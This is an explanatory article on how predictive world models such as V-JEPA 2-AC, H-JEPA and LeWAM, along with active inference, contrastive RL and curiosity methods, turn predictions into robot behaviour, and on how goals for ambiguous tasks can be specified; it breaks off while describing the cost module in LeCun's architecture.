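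Each action is seven numbers describing the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The planner considered only movements of up to about 13 cm, because larger ones were unusual in the training data. Its goal cost is the sum of the absolute differences between the latent states, not the squared differences. Plans A, B and C would then have costs of 2, 3 and 3, so the planner would still choose A.

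The simplest task was to move the gripper to the position shown in a goal image. In all three tests that the team measured in detail, the gripper came within 4 cm of its target. The researchers also calculated the goal cost for many possible movements from one starting point. The movement with the lowest goal cost went in the right direction but only about half as far as it should have. Replanning makes this error fairly harmless, because the arm can cover the remaining distance in its next few steps.

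Tasks with objects were harder. The team compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded actions. Octo had learned from more than a million robot recordings, and the team then trained it further on the whole DROID collection, from which V-JEPA 2-AC's 62 hours also came. Each laboratory ran ten trials per task, and these are the averages:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
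| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup it is holding | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box it is holding | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These percentages are rough, since a success rate of 65% in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate between about 43% and 82%. The arm also did better at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it, which is odd because it has to grasp the box before it can place it. On most tasks, the advantage over Octo is large enough to be clear despite this uncertainty, but not on moving a box.

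In the second laboratory, the team also planned with Cosmos, a video generator that they had trained further on DROID. It succeeded in 80% of the reaching trials and 20% of the attempts to grasp the box, but failed every attempt to grasp the cup or to pick up and place either object. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds, even though V-JEPA 2-AC considered ten times as many plans in each round. A pick-and-place attempt takes 18 actions, so planning alone would take about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos. Cosmos's slowness limited its search, so these trials did not test how well it would do with as many plans as V-JEPA 2-AC.

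Sixteen seconds per action is still slow. The delay is acceptable for a stationary cup on a table, but a rolling ball would be gone before the arm moved.

People also did an important part of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied three goal images, which showed the object in the gripper, then near its destination, and finally in place. The system worked towards each image in turn for a fixed number of steps (4, 10 and 4). In the comparison with Cosmos, the planner looked only one action ahead. Given only the final image, such a planner might move the empty gripper straight to the destination, because that would make the scene look more like the goal, while fetching the object might not.

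Another problem is that the model has to determine from the camera image which way "left" or "forward" is for the robot, often when the robot's base is out of view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well in all their experiments. They also note that an image is often an inconvenient way to state a goal, and suggest connecting such models to language models so that people can describe the goal in words.

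### Why long plans go wrong

Several obstacles make it hard for the planner to replace the extra goal images by looking further ahead. The best-known is that errors accumulate as the model uses its own predictions as input.

For a simple picture of how this happens, suppose every step adds a new error of 0.1 and multiplies the existing error by k. After H steps, the total error is

0.1 × (1 + k + k² + … + k^(H−1))

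If k = 1, the error after ten steps is 1. If small differences in position grow, so that k = 1.2, the error is 0.7 after five steps and 2.6 after ten. An error of 2 was enough to make the planner choose plan C over plan A. If k = 0.8, the error never exceeds 0.5, so accumulation is much less of a problem in situations that settle down, such as a ball rolling into a bowl.

Assran and colleagues tried to limit this problem during training by adding a loss for two-step rollouts, in which the predictor starts from its own output. Gao and Xu's version of LeWorldModel avoids most of the feedback by predicting up to 25 actions ahead directly. Over 50 steps, its error was lower than LeWorldModel's at every point they measured and grew more slowly in all four environments. Average planning success across seven random seeds rose from 81.2% to 85.7%.

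Training on longer predictions does not always help. When Gao and Xu trained LeWorldModel on its own multi-step rollouts, its average success fell from 85.8% to 79.0% in their single-seed comparison. A version that predicted the state 25 actions ahead directly, without learning to predict the states in between, reached 71.0%.

They also tested a way to make the planner avoid unreliable predictions. For each plan, their model predicted the final state once directly and once through an intermediate state, and the planner added a penalty if the two predictions disagreed. This raised average success from 90.5% to 92.0%. The penalty misses errors when the two predictions agree but are both wrong.

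Even with a perfect model, a planner still has to search for a good plan. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 plans of five steps and 10 billion plans of ten steps. The goal cost can also be a poor guide over long distances. In a maze, a robot just across a wall from the goal may appear to have almost arrived, although it has to move away from the goal to reach it.

### How H-JEPA plans through subgoals

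H-JEPA, the stack of models that predict over increasingly long timescales, divides a long task into shorter ones. With three levels, the planner first searches at the top level for a coarse plan that ends at the goal. The first latent state predicted along that plan becomes a subgoal for the middle level. The middle level's plan provides a nearer subgoal for the lowest level, which finds the actions that the robot carries out. Because the model predicts the subgoals, people don't have to supply photographs of them.

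The lower levels minimise this cost:

C = ‖E(ẑ) − s‖²

Here ẑ is the latent state that the lower level predicts, E is the encoder of the level above, and s is the subgoal. E(ẑ) and s are compared in the higher level's more abstract latent space, so the lower level must bring a walking robot to the right place but need not match a particular pose.

Zhang and colleagues tested H-JEPA on 50 tasks in each of four simulated environments, with three random seeds. In Visual AntMaze, a four-legged robot had to reach a place three maze cells away, which took an expert 82 steps on average. The single-level system was LeWorldModel.

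| Environment | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual AntMaze | 18.0% | 39.3% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| FourRoom | 40.7% | 81.3% | 96.0% | 80.0% |
| Cube | 32.0% | 47.3% | 60.0% | 55.3% |
| Push-T | 40.0% | 45.3% | 17.3% | 0.7% |

The rise from 18% to 73% in Visual AntMaze seems to depend on combining subgoals with more abstract latent states, and it did not require more computation during planning. The three-level H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as a hierarchy that used subgoals but had the same latent space at every level. When Zhang and colleagues planned without subgoals, using only the lowest level of the three-level H-JEPA but measuring the distance to the goal in a higher level's latent space, the best success rate was 22.0%.

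Subgoals also gave the planner a more reliable measure of progress. The researchers measured how consistently the distance to the target fell along expert trajectories, on a scale where 1 means that it fell at every step. Across the four environments, scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.75 when the target was the final goal and from 0.89 to 1.00 when it was the next subgoal.

The clear failure was on Push-T, where two levels helped slightly, but a third reduced success to 17.3% and a fourth reduced it to almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is a shortage of training data. A three-level model needs clips of at least 61 steps and a four-level model needs at least 121, but Push-T recordings last only 125 steps on average. The three-level model could therefore use only 58% as many clips as LeWorldModel, and the four-level model only 14%.

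A shortage of clips would explain the four-level Push-T result well but the three-level result less well. In the four-level model, even the lowest level failed when it planned alone. In the three-level model, the lowest level reached 30.7% alone, so the subgoals from above made its plans worse. The four-level model for Cube still succeeded in 55.3% of trials with only 42% as many clips as LeWorldModel. Training on longer Push-T recordings would show whether the shortage of clips is to blame.

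The type of data matters as well as the amount. In a separate test on Visual AntMaze, Zhang and colleagues trained the two levels of a hierarchy on different recordings. When the lower level learned from noisy exploration and the upper level from purposeful walks towards a goal, the system succeeded in 67% of trials. When the datasets were swapped, it succeeded in 2%. Apparently, the lower level needs data showing the results of many different movements, while the upper level needs examples of progress towards a goal.

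H-JEPA has not yet controlled a physical robot. Zhang and colleagues used the DROID videos of real robots to show that its planned paths were closer than a single-level model's to the paths human operators had chosen. This is a weak test of whether the plans would work. On the same measure in the simulated Cube task, every successful attempt scored above a certain threshold, but so did many failed ones.

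### Learning which actions to try

All these planners start their search with little information about which actions are sensible. Assran and colleagues suggested training a policy to provide the planner's starting point. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, October 2026) does something similar by training a world model together with an action proposer, a network that generates candidate actions from recent frames, a goal image and the number of steps left. The whole system has about 17 million parameters.

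The world model learns to predict the next latent state, as in LeWorldModel. The proposer learns from the recorded actions by flow matching, a method that teaches a network to turn random noise into realistic data. During training, the program mixes a recorded action sequence A with noise ε:

A⁽ˢ⁾ = (1 − s)ε + sA

As s goes from 0 to 1, the mixture changes from pure noise to the recorded sequence. The proposer receives this mixture and learns to estimate A − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded actions. After training, it can start from fresh noise and follow its estimates to a new action sequence. Different noise gives different proposals, which helps when there are several good routes. In a test with two doors, the proposer used both. A simpler version that learned to output the average action mostly used one door and sometimes hit the wall.

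LeWAM plans by proposing several action sequences, predicting their results with the world model, and improving them with a few steps of gradient descent. It then carries out the first five actions of the best-scoring plan and starts again. Across ten simulated tasks, it reached the goal in 93.5% of trials on average, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. The difference was largest when a robot had to handle objects. In Transport, which requires two arms to work together, success rose from 2.8% to 83.3%. A planner that proposes random movements may never touch the object. The object's predicted position is then the same for every plan, so the scores give little guidance.

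Fu and colleagues also tested the parts of LeWAM separately, which helps to show where the improvement comes from:

| System | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, cross-entropy planning | 92.4% | 63.8% |
| LeWAM's world model, cross-entropy planning | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| LeWAM's proposer, no planning | 85.3% | 100% |
| LeWAM's proposer and planning | 98.7% | 100% |

Across four tasks, the proposer alone succeeded in 86.7% of trials on average, and planning raised this to 91.5%. Planning added 13 percentage points in Push-T but nothing in Cube, where the proposer alone solved every trial. LeWAM could therefore achieve most of its success on these tasks without predicting the results of its actions when it acts. Training the proposer and world model together made the world model better for planning in Cube but worse in Push-T.

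LeWAM still uses no reward, but its proposer learns which actions people or programs chose, which a pure prediction loss does not teach. In several of the datasets, those people or programs were experts. Recordings of poor performance can also be useful, because every recording shows one way to get from an earlier frame to a later one. But the proposer is not trained to suggest kinds of movement that never occur in its data, and the gradient steps change its proposals only slightly.

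Learned proposals also help with distant goals, but more in some tasks than others. When the goal was 100 steps away, LeWAM's success rate averaged 46.2% across four tasks, compared with 10.9% for LeWorldModel. In Cube, LeWAM succeeded in 82.0% of trials at that distance and LeWorldModel in 4.0%. In Puzzle, where the robot has to press buttons in the right order, LeWAM's success rate fell from 74.0% at 25 steps to 3.3% at 100.

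Fu and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers had measured success in Cube. The original rule counted only the cube's position, and a robot that did nothing succeeded in 42.7% of trials because the cube often started close enough to its target. When they also required the gripper to reach its goal position, the figure fell to 2.7%. Older results for this task, such as LeWorldModel's 74% in Gao and Xu's comparison, are therefore less impressive than they look.

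Good proposals also make planning much faster. LeWAM took about 20 milliseconds per plan, while LeWorldModel took between 400 and 800. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) describes a different system, also called LeWAM, that searches over the proposer's starting noise instead of adjusting the actions directly. This improved average performance, but planning was slow and still required a goal when the system acted.

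Fu and colleagues tested the proposer on a physical robot arm, without planning or goal images, after training it on 100 to 200 human demonstrations of each task. It succeeded in 30 of 90 trials across three tasks, compared with 35 for Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method. These trials show that the proposer can control a real robot, but they did not test planning with LeWAM's world model.

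## What other ways are there to turn predictions into behaviour?

Planning towards a goal image requires someone to supply the image and the robot to search through possible plans before it moves. Direct future prediction, active inference, contrastive goal reaching and curiosity each avoid at least one of these drawbacks. They all rely on prediction, but each also includes something that does part of what a reward does.

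### Predicting health and ammunition

Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016), in *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, trained an agent to play the shooting game Doom by predicting a few numbers that the game shows to its players: ammunition, health and monsters killed. For every possible action, a network predicts how much each of these measurements will have changed after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. The agent then takes the action with the highest score:

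score(a) = g · F(o, a, g)

Here o is the current observation, F(o, a, g) is the list of predicted changes after action a, and g is the goal vector, a list of weights that a person can choose at run time. The dot means the program multiplies each change by its weight and adds the results.

For example, suppose the network predicts that shooting will change ammunition by −0.2, health by −0.4 and kills by +1 (in scaled units), and that fetching a health kit will change only health, by +0.8. With weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, shooting scores 0.7 and fetching the kit scores 0.4, so the agent shoots. If the person changes the weights to 0, 1 and 0, shooting scores −0.4 and fetching the kit scores 0.8, so the agent fetches the kit, even though the network hasn't changed.

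The agent learns from its own play, which starts out random, by reducing the squared difference between the predicted and actual changes. It doesn't search over sequences of actions or predict images. The network needs the goal as an input because health 32 steps later depends on what the agent does in the meantime.

Dosovitskiy and Koltun compared this method with DQN and A3C, two leading reinforcement learning methods of the time. All three trained for 50 million steps:

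| Scenario | DQN | A3C | Direct future prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health kits in one room (final health) | 89.1 | 97.5 | 97.7 |
| Health kits and poison in a maze (final health) | 25.4 | 59.3 | 84.1 |
| Battle in a maze (kills) | 1.2 | 5.6 | 33.5 |
| Battle in a harder maze (kills) | 0.4 | 6.7 | 16.5 |

Their agent also won a track of the 2016 Visual Doom AI Competition, beating the second-best entry by more than 50%. These results are old and don't show how the method would compare with current reinforcement learning.

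The results are still useful for understanding why prediction helped. In the battles, DQN and A3C maximised the same weighted sum of ammunition, health and kills as the full method, so the agents had the same goal but learned from different feedback. Learning to predict health and ammunition as well as kills made the agent better at killing monsters. In a battle with varied wall textures, the full method averaged 22.6 kills, compared with 10.3 when the network predicted only kills and 5.0 when it predicted only kills at a single future time.

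The agent could also switch goals, but mainly to goals like those it had trained on. When the test goal was health alone, an agent trained with one fixed set of weights averaged a final health of 2.7, compared with 77.8 for an agent trained with random positive weights. The second agent did badly when the goal was to save ammunition and health while avoiding kills, which requires a negative weight on kills. An agent trained with negative weights finished that task with a health of 83.6 and no kills.

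The goal vector serves as the reward. As Dosovitskiy and Koltun point out, ordinary reward is a special case of their method, in which the only measurement is the reward and its weight shrinks with time. The advantage is that a person can change the weights after training. But the goal can only refer to what the designers chose to measure, so this agent couldn't follow an instruction to stay out of a particular room.

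### Active inference

Active inference began in neuroscience as a theory of how the brain perceives and acts. To build an agent this way, a designer describes the goal as a probability distribution over observations, giving high probabilities to the ones the agent should get. For example, the designer of a robot that should stay charged would give a high probability to a full-battery reading and a low one to an empty-battery reading. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) describes the agent as choosing actions that reduce surprise relative to these preferred outcomes.

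To compare plans, the agent calculates the expected free energy of each and picks the plan with the lowest. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt (2021), in *Contrastive Active Inference*, split this quantity into parts, the two most important of which are

G = −E[log p̃(o)] − E[D(q(s|o) ‖ q(s))]

In the first, goal-seeking term, p̃(o) is the preferred probability of a future observation o, and E is an average over the outcomes that the model predicts. In the second, information-seeking term, D measures how much the observation changes the agent's estimate of the hidden state of its surroundings, from q(s) before the observation to q(s|o) afterwards. A plan therefore gets a lower G if it should teach the agent something.

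Suppose the preferred probability is 0.9 for seeing food and 0.1 for not seeing it, which gives penalties of 0.11 and 2.30. Entering an empty corridor that the agent already knows has a G of 2.30. Entering an unexplored room, where the model predicts no food but an information gain of 0.5 units, has a G of 1.80, so the agent explores the room. If the agent already knows where to find food, going there has a G of only 0.11, so it does that instead.

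The best-known objection to this theory is the dark-room problem. If an agent acts to avoid surprise, it should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing in it is hard to predict. Defenders reply that surprise depends on which observations the agent prefers. An animal that expects to be fed would find hunger surprising, so a dark room without food would be a bad place to stay. The agent also has little left to learn in the room, so other plans score better on the information-seeking term.

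This reply answers the objection, but only by relying on the preferences, because prediction alone doesn't make the dark room bad. In an artificial agent, someone has to choose preferences that make it bad, which is much the same job as choosing a reward.

Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, set p̃(o) proportional to e^r(o), where r(o) is a reward. The goal-seeking term then equals −r(o) plus a constant, so minimising it is the same as maximising the reward. The information-seeking term, however, depends on what the agent already knows. An agent may learn a lot from its first visit to a room and almost nothing from its tenth, so no fixed reward for being in the room could replace this term.

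*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) presents this as an advantage over reinforcement learning, where engineers typically add exploration as a separate bonus. But someone still has to decide how much weight to give information relative to reward. Nuijten and de Vries show that dividing the reward in the preferences by a number τ has the same effect as multiplying the information terms by τ. One setting worked for all four of their tasks, though, while the best bonus for a competing method ranged from 0 to 10.

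### How well does active inference work?

Mazzaglia and colleagues used a goal image as the preferred observation. Their contrastive method trains a network to score how well an observation matches a latent state, using unrelated observations as counterexamples. A second network then learns a policy that leads to latent states matching the goal image, so the system doesn't have to generate future images.

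On Reacher, the task with a two-jointed arm, the contrastive agent reached stable high scores faster than the other agents, including Dreamer, which received the task's reward. An active-inference agent that compared images pixel by pixel failed in every run, because most of the image stays the same when the arm moves. On that agent's scale, one clearly wrong pose scored 0.98 and the goal scored 1.00.

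With distracting video backgrounds, Dreamer failed and the contrastive agent succeeded, even though its goal image had the original plain background. A version of Dreamer that used contrastive learning and still relied on the reward also succeeded, so the advantage came from avoiding image reconstruction rather than from active inference. Nuijten and de Vries note that the 2021 method leaves out the information-seeking term. Without that term, the method is close to LeWorldModel's goal-image planning, except that it learns a policy instead of searching for each action.

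Nuijten and de Vries kept the information terms. Their agent learned a world model from scratch on four small control tasks, such as swinging a pendulum upright, in which the reward was the same everywhere except near the goal. They compared it with PETS, a reinforcement learning method that plans with several learned models, and gave PETS the best exploration bonus for each task. These are the average shares of time spent at the goal in the tenth episode:

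| Task | Active inference | Without information terms | PETS with bonus | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 33% | 32% |
| Acrobot | 21% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| Cart-pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 5% |

Without the information terms, the agent stayed near its start in the first three tasks because the goal lay beyond the planner's horizon, so all plans looked equally good. This behaviour resembles the dark-room problem but has a different cause. In cart-pole, random movements often swing the pole upright, so the agent found the goal without having to explore.

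These results are good evidence that seeking information helps when rewards are rare, but not that an agent can do without a reward, because the researchers gave this agent the reward function. They describe the work as a proof of concept. When they added walls to the cart-pole track, no method succeeded.

A broader test gave a different result. *AXIOM* (2025) describes an active-inference agent from the company VERSES that learns simple video games within 10,000 steps. The developers built in the assumption that a scene consists of objects that mostly move along simple paths. They compared AXIOM with two reinforcement learning systems, DreamerV3 and BBF, on ten games of their own design. AXIOM had the highest average score in six games, tied with the better of the other two systems in two, and came last in two.

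AXIOM's goal-seeking term is also based on predicted reward. Without the information-seeking term, the average score was higher in eight of the ten games, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. This version simply planned for reward with an object-based model, and it still did well. AXIOM's success is therefore stronger evidence for the value of its model than for active inference.

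*Distributional Active Inference* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which active inference performed about as well as reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks. Such results need the same caution, because Mazzaglia and colleagues point out that several active inference experiments used rewards from the environment as the preferences.

### Learning which futures follow from an action

Contrastive reinforcement learning trains a network to recognise which states tend to come later, at any distance, after a given action. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, set out the method:

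1. The program picks a state s and an action a from a recording, together with a state s⁺ that occurred later in the same recording. Short gaps are more common than long ones.
2. It also picks an unrelated state s⁻ at random from the recordings.
3. One encoder turns the state and action into a list of numbers, φ(s, a). Another turns each possible future state into a list ψ of the same length.
4. The program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results to get a score, f.
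5. Training raises the score of the real future and lowers the score of the unrelated state.

The loss is

L = −log σ(f(s, a, s⁺)) − log(1 − σ(f(s, a, s⁻)))

where σ converts a score into a number between 0 and 1. If training succeeds perfectly, the score of a goal g becomes

f(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)]

which compares how often g follows this action with how often it occurs among future states in general. Suppose the goal makes up 2% of future states overall, 8% after a step left and 1% after a step right. The scores are log 4 = 1.39 for left and log 0.5 = −0.69 for right, so the agent should go left.

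A policy network learns to choose the action with the highest score for each goal, so the agent doesn't need to search when it acts. The agent also never uses its own predictions as input, which avoids one source of accumulating errors. But the scores depend on how the agent behaved in the recordings. If the agent usually wandered off after stepping left, stepping left gets a low score even if it is the best way to the goal. The agent therefore has to keep collecting data as it improves.

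*Three Steps at a Time* (2026) calls the method self-supervised because its recordings contain no rewards. But Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the ideal score contains a value function for one particular reward, the probability of being at the goal on the next step. The agent never receives or calculates this reward. A person supplies a goal state, and the training method fixes the rest of the objective, which is to get there soon and stay there. This suits stacking blocks, but the person has no separate way to ask for a gentler or safer route.

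### Deeper networks and taller towers

Contrastive agents have improved a great deal since 2022. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues increased the networks' depth from the usual 4 layers to 64 in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025). Performance rose 2- to 5-fold in robot-arm tasks and more than 50-fold in simulated humanoid tasks. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal. With 16, it walked upright, and with 256, it learned to vault over a wall in a maze.

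The extra depth helped partly because the agents collected better data. When a deep network learned only from data collected by a shallow one, it did about as poorly as another shallow network. Depth also brought little benefit when the agent learned from a fixed dataset, so the large gains may not carry over to systems that learn from existing data.

*Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2026) compared a contrastive agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that was given detailed rewards people had designed for each task. The contrastive agent received no reward but matched or beat PPO in 12 of 18 tasks. It did well when it chose from a fixed list of actions, but worse than PPO when actions were continuous, as they are for most robots.

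They also tried seven reasonable rewards and seven reasonable goals in each of two multi-agent tasks. Performance varied much more with the choice of reward than with the choice of goal, and even rough goals worked fairly well. This suggests that goals are easier to design than rewards in these tasks, but both tasks have a clear end state, and the result may not hold for tasks without one.

Distant goals are still hard for a single policy, so *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) adds waypoints. Its encoder places every state on a sphere, so the program can calculate waypoints along the arc from the current state to the goal. In the simplest case, if the current state and the goal are 90° apart, two waypoints would lie at 30° and 60°. The full method also learns a rotation that represents the direction of time, because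 knocking down a tower is much easier than building one. The program uses this rotation to estimate how many waypoints each task needs.

The agent learned to build towers of up to eight cubes without rewards, demonstrations or earlier data. Two established curiosity methods never succeeded in a billion steps. Those methods look for novelty rather than towers, so their failure mainly shows how unlikely an agent is to build a tower by chance.

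### Curiosity and the noisy television

A predictive model can only learn about places that appear in its data. Curiosity methods collect that data by giving the agent an intrinsic reward for going where the model has something to learn. The simplest version, Schmidhuber's, rewards the agent for prediction error. Once the model has learned to predict a place, the reward there disappears and the agent moves on.

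Rewarding an agent for its prediction errors fails if some errors never disappear. For example, a television might show a black or a white screen at random. If black is 0 and white is 1, the model's best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is always 0.25. A curious agent could watch forever, because the television keeps producing reward after the rest of the house has become predictable. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes this noisy-television problem as still unsolved in general.

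One remedy is to measure disagreement between several models instead of error. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) introduced this as an intrinsic reward, and Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, built it into an agent called Plan2Explore. The reward is the variance of the models' predictions:

D = Σ (μₖ − μ̄)² / (K − 1)

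Here μₖ is the prediction of model k, μ̄ is the average prediction, and K is the number of models, which was five in Plan2Explore. Suppose five new models predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the television. D is then 0.1, so the agent has a reason to watch. After enough examples, all five predict about 0.5. The error is still 0.25, but D is close to zero, so the agent leaves.

This answer depends on the models training on enough examples for their predictions to agree. A television with thousands of different images could keep the agent watching for much longer than one with two. The models can also agree on a wrong prediction, in which case the agent has no incentive to return and correct it.

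*Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes rewarding the agent for learning progress instead, meaning how much its model has improved. The agent earns a reward if its prediction error in a new room falls from 0.25 to 0.10, but earns nothing from the television, where the error stays at 0.25.

An agent with a goal is less easily distracted by unpredictable noise. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested agents in a simulated building with a noisy television in one room. An agent with a novelty bonus spent two to four times as long in that room as a contrastive goal-reaching agent. The two differed less in task success, which fell by about 11% for the agent with the novelty bonus and 8% for the goal-reaching agent.

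### Exploring first and getting the task later

Plan2Explore uses its world model to find new places before visiting them. It simulates sequences of actions and trains an exploration policy to reach states where the five models' predictions should differ. The agent then follows this policy, adds the new recordings to its data and retrains the models. An agent that measures novelty only after reaching a place is slower because the place is no longer new by then.

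After Plan2Explore finishes exploring, the researchers give it a reward function for a task. It uses this function to label its stored recordings, then trains a policy for the task on predicted trajectories, without further contact with the environment. Across 20 control tasks with camera images, Plan2Explore performed nearly as well as Dreamer, which had received the task reward throughout training.

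Plan2Explore's main advantage was flexibility. Sekar and colleagues trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then used the data it collected to train policies for running backward and for flipping forward and backward. For these new tasks, Dreamer's data was little better than data from random exploration. Plan2Explore did well on all four tasks because its data covered more than running forward.

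### Is intrinsic reward an alternative to reward?

By Sutton and Barto's definition, a curiosity-driven agent is still a reinforcement learner, even though its own computer calculates the reward. The noisy television shows that designers can choose an intrinsic reward badly, as they can any other reward.

A curious agent can collect data without a task reward. In Plan2Explore, the world model learns from prediction, the exploration policy learns from intrinsic reward, and the final policy learns from a task reward. An engineer could replace the final policy with planning towards a goal image. Reward would then affect only which recordings the model learns from, as it did when LeWorldModel trained on recordings of a Reacher policy that had been trained with reward.

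However, curiosity can't replace the goal. Disagreement and learning progress shrink towards zero as the model learns, so an agent driven only by curiosity has no reason to clean a house it has fully explored.

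## Does prediction remove the need for a clear reward when a task is ambiguous?

People often ask for things without describing exactly what they want. Someone who says "clear the table" may be happy with the plates in the dishwasher or stacked by the sink, and may not have thought about the vase at all. It is hard to write a reward for such a task. Some researchers argue that a system that learns by prediction doesn't need one, for these reasons:

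1. Many real tasks have no well-specified reward.
2. A predictive model can learn from every observation without a reward.
3. When the system has to act, a person can give it a goal in a looser form, such as a picture of the result.
4. One model can therefore do tasks that nobody could have scored in advance.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that learning from action depends on well-specified rewards, which are "rarely available in naturalistic settings". LeCun (2022) argues in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* that a machine should learn as much as it can by watching, because trying things out in the real world is expensive and dangerous, and a reward gives little information about each attempt.

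In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that a person can specify a target state and let the system search for actions that lead to it. His slides *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025) make a similar claim, that this kind of search can solve new problems without further learning. One of his examples of what machines still lack is the ability to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher, which any ten-year-old can do without being taught.

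A target state, such as a photograph of the desired result, is usually more specific than a reward, which can give the same score to many different results. The claim that a target state is "looser" is therefore the weakest part of the argument.

### Five ways to ask for a clear table

Suppose there are six dirty dishes and a vase on the table. The owner would accept each dish in the dishwasher or by the sink, and the vase on the table or on the sideboard. That makes 2⁷ = 128 acceptable arrangements.

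An engineer could write a reward by hand that subtracts one point for every dish left on the table. Alternatively, the owner could supply a goal photograph with all six dishes in the dishwasher and the vase on the table, and the planner could count the objects that are in a different place. A real planner would compare latent states instead of counting objects, but counting makes the problem easier to see. In each of these outcomes, the vase stays on the table:

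| Outcome | Acceptable? | Dishes left on the table | Differences from the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six dishes in the dishwasher | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| All six dishes by the sink | Yes | 0 | 6 |
| Five in the dishwasher, one by the sink | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Five in the dishwasher, one left on the table | No | 1 | 1 |
| All six dishes in the bin | No | 0 | 6 |

The hand-written reward for clearing the table gives a perfect score to a robot that throws the dishes away. The engineer can add penalties for putting dishes in the bin, on the floor, and so on. With each penalty, the engineer decides one part of what "clear" means, in advance, for every household that will use the robot.

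The photograph rules out the bin only if the robot can copy it exactly. If the dishwasher has room for just five dishes, the sixth counts as one difference wherever it goes, so the planner has no reason to put it by the sink instead of leaving it on the table or throwing it away. The planner also prefers leaving one dirty plate on the table to stacking all six dishes by the sink, although only the second is acceptable. One remedy is to supply several photographs and measure the distance to the nearest:

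C = min over g of ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

Here ẑ_H is the predicted final latent state and z_g is the latent state of photograph g. Covering every acceptable arrangement would take 128 photographs. The owner could avoid most of that work by marking which parts of one photograph matter, but this amounts to writing part of the goal cost by hand.

A text instruction is much better at leaving details open. "No dirty dishes on the table" covers all 128 arrangements in six words. However, the planner needs a numerical score, so the system needs another model to rate how well a predicted result matches the words. The instruction doesn't rule out throwing the dishes in the bin, so this scoring model must have learned from its training data that people who clear a table want to keep their plates. The owner may find out how the model resolved the ambiguity only when the robot acts. H-JEPA can't yet take such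 instructions, and Zhang and colleagues leave text goals to future work.

A learned preference model gets its scores from people's choices between pairs of outcomes. A common version assumes that

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the score that the model learns for each outcome. If people choose the dishwasher over the sink half of the time, the two outcomes get equal scores, so the robot can do either. If they choose the sink over the bin 99% of the time, the sink's score is higher by log 99, or about 4.6. This handles a task with many good results much better than a photograph does.

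But the same 50% can also come from disagreement, as when half of the households want their leftovers kept and the other half want them thrown away. The model learns that either choice is acceptable, although every household has a preference. The task remains ambiguous until someone decides whose preferences to collect. The learned score is also an ordinary reward, and engineers routinely use such scores to train language models by reinforcement learning.

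Finally, the system could predict the results of several plans, show the owner a picture of each result, and carry out the plan the owner picks. A choice among four pictures carries at most two bits of information, far less than a photograph, but all of it is about what the owner wants. The owner doesn't have to think of the vase beforehand, because it will be in the pictures. This is the only one of the five methods that needs a predictive model, because the owner chooses before the system acts.

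Showing the owner pictures of predicted outcomes also depends the most on the model being right. A JEPA predicts latent states, so it needs a separate network to turn them into pictures, and that network can't reliably show what the encoder left out. LeWorldModel's latent states, for example, encoded the orientation of a cube poorly. If a model encodes the orientation of a glass as poorly, the owner might approve a picture of an upright glass when the plan would spill it. The planner can show only a few of the thousands of outcomes it could predict, so it also needs a rough measure of a good result to choose which ones to show.

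### Where the goal comes from in LeCun's architecture

LeCun's 2022 paper contains a detailed proposal for a machine that acts on predictions and has no external reward. It has six modules:

- The perception module estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
- The world model fills in what the sensors missed and predicts the states that would follow from a sequence of actions.
- The actor proposes action sequences and improves them.
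- The cost module gives each state a number, which measures the system's "discomfort".
- The short-term memory stores states together with their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

The modules plan much as LeWorldModel does, except that LeCun's design adds up the costs of all the predicted states, so a plan that passes through a dangerous state scores worse even if it ends well. The system can also train a policy to imitate the plans it finds, which lets it carry out familiar tasks without searching.

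The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

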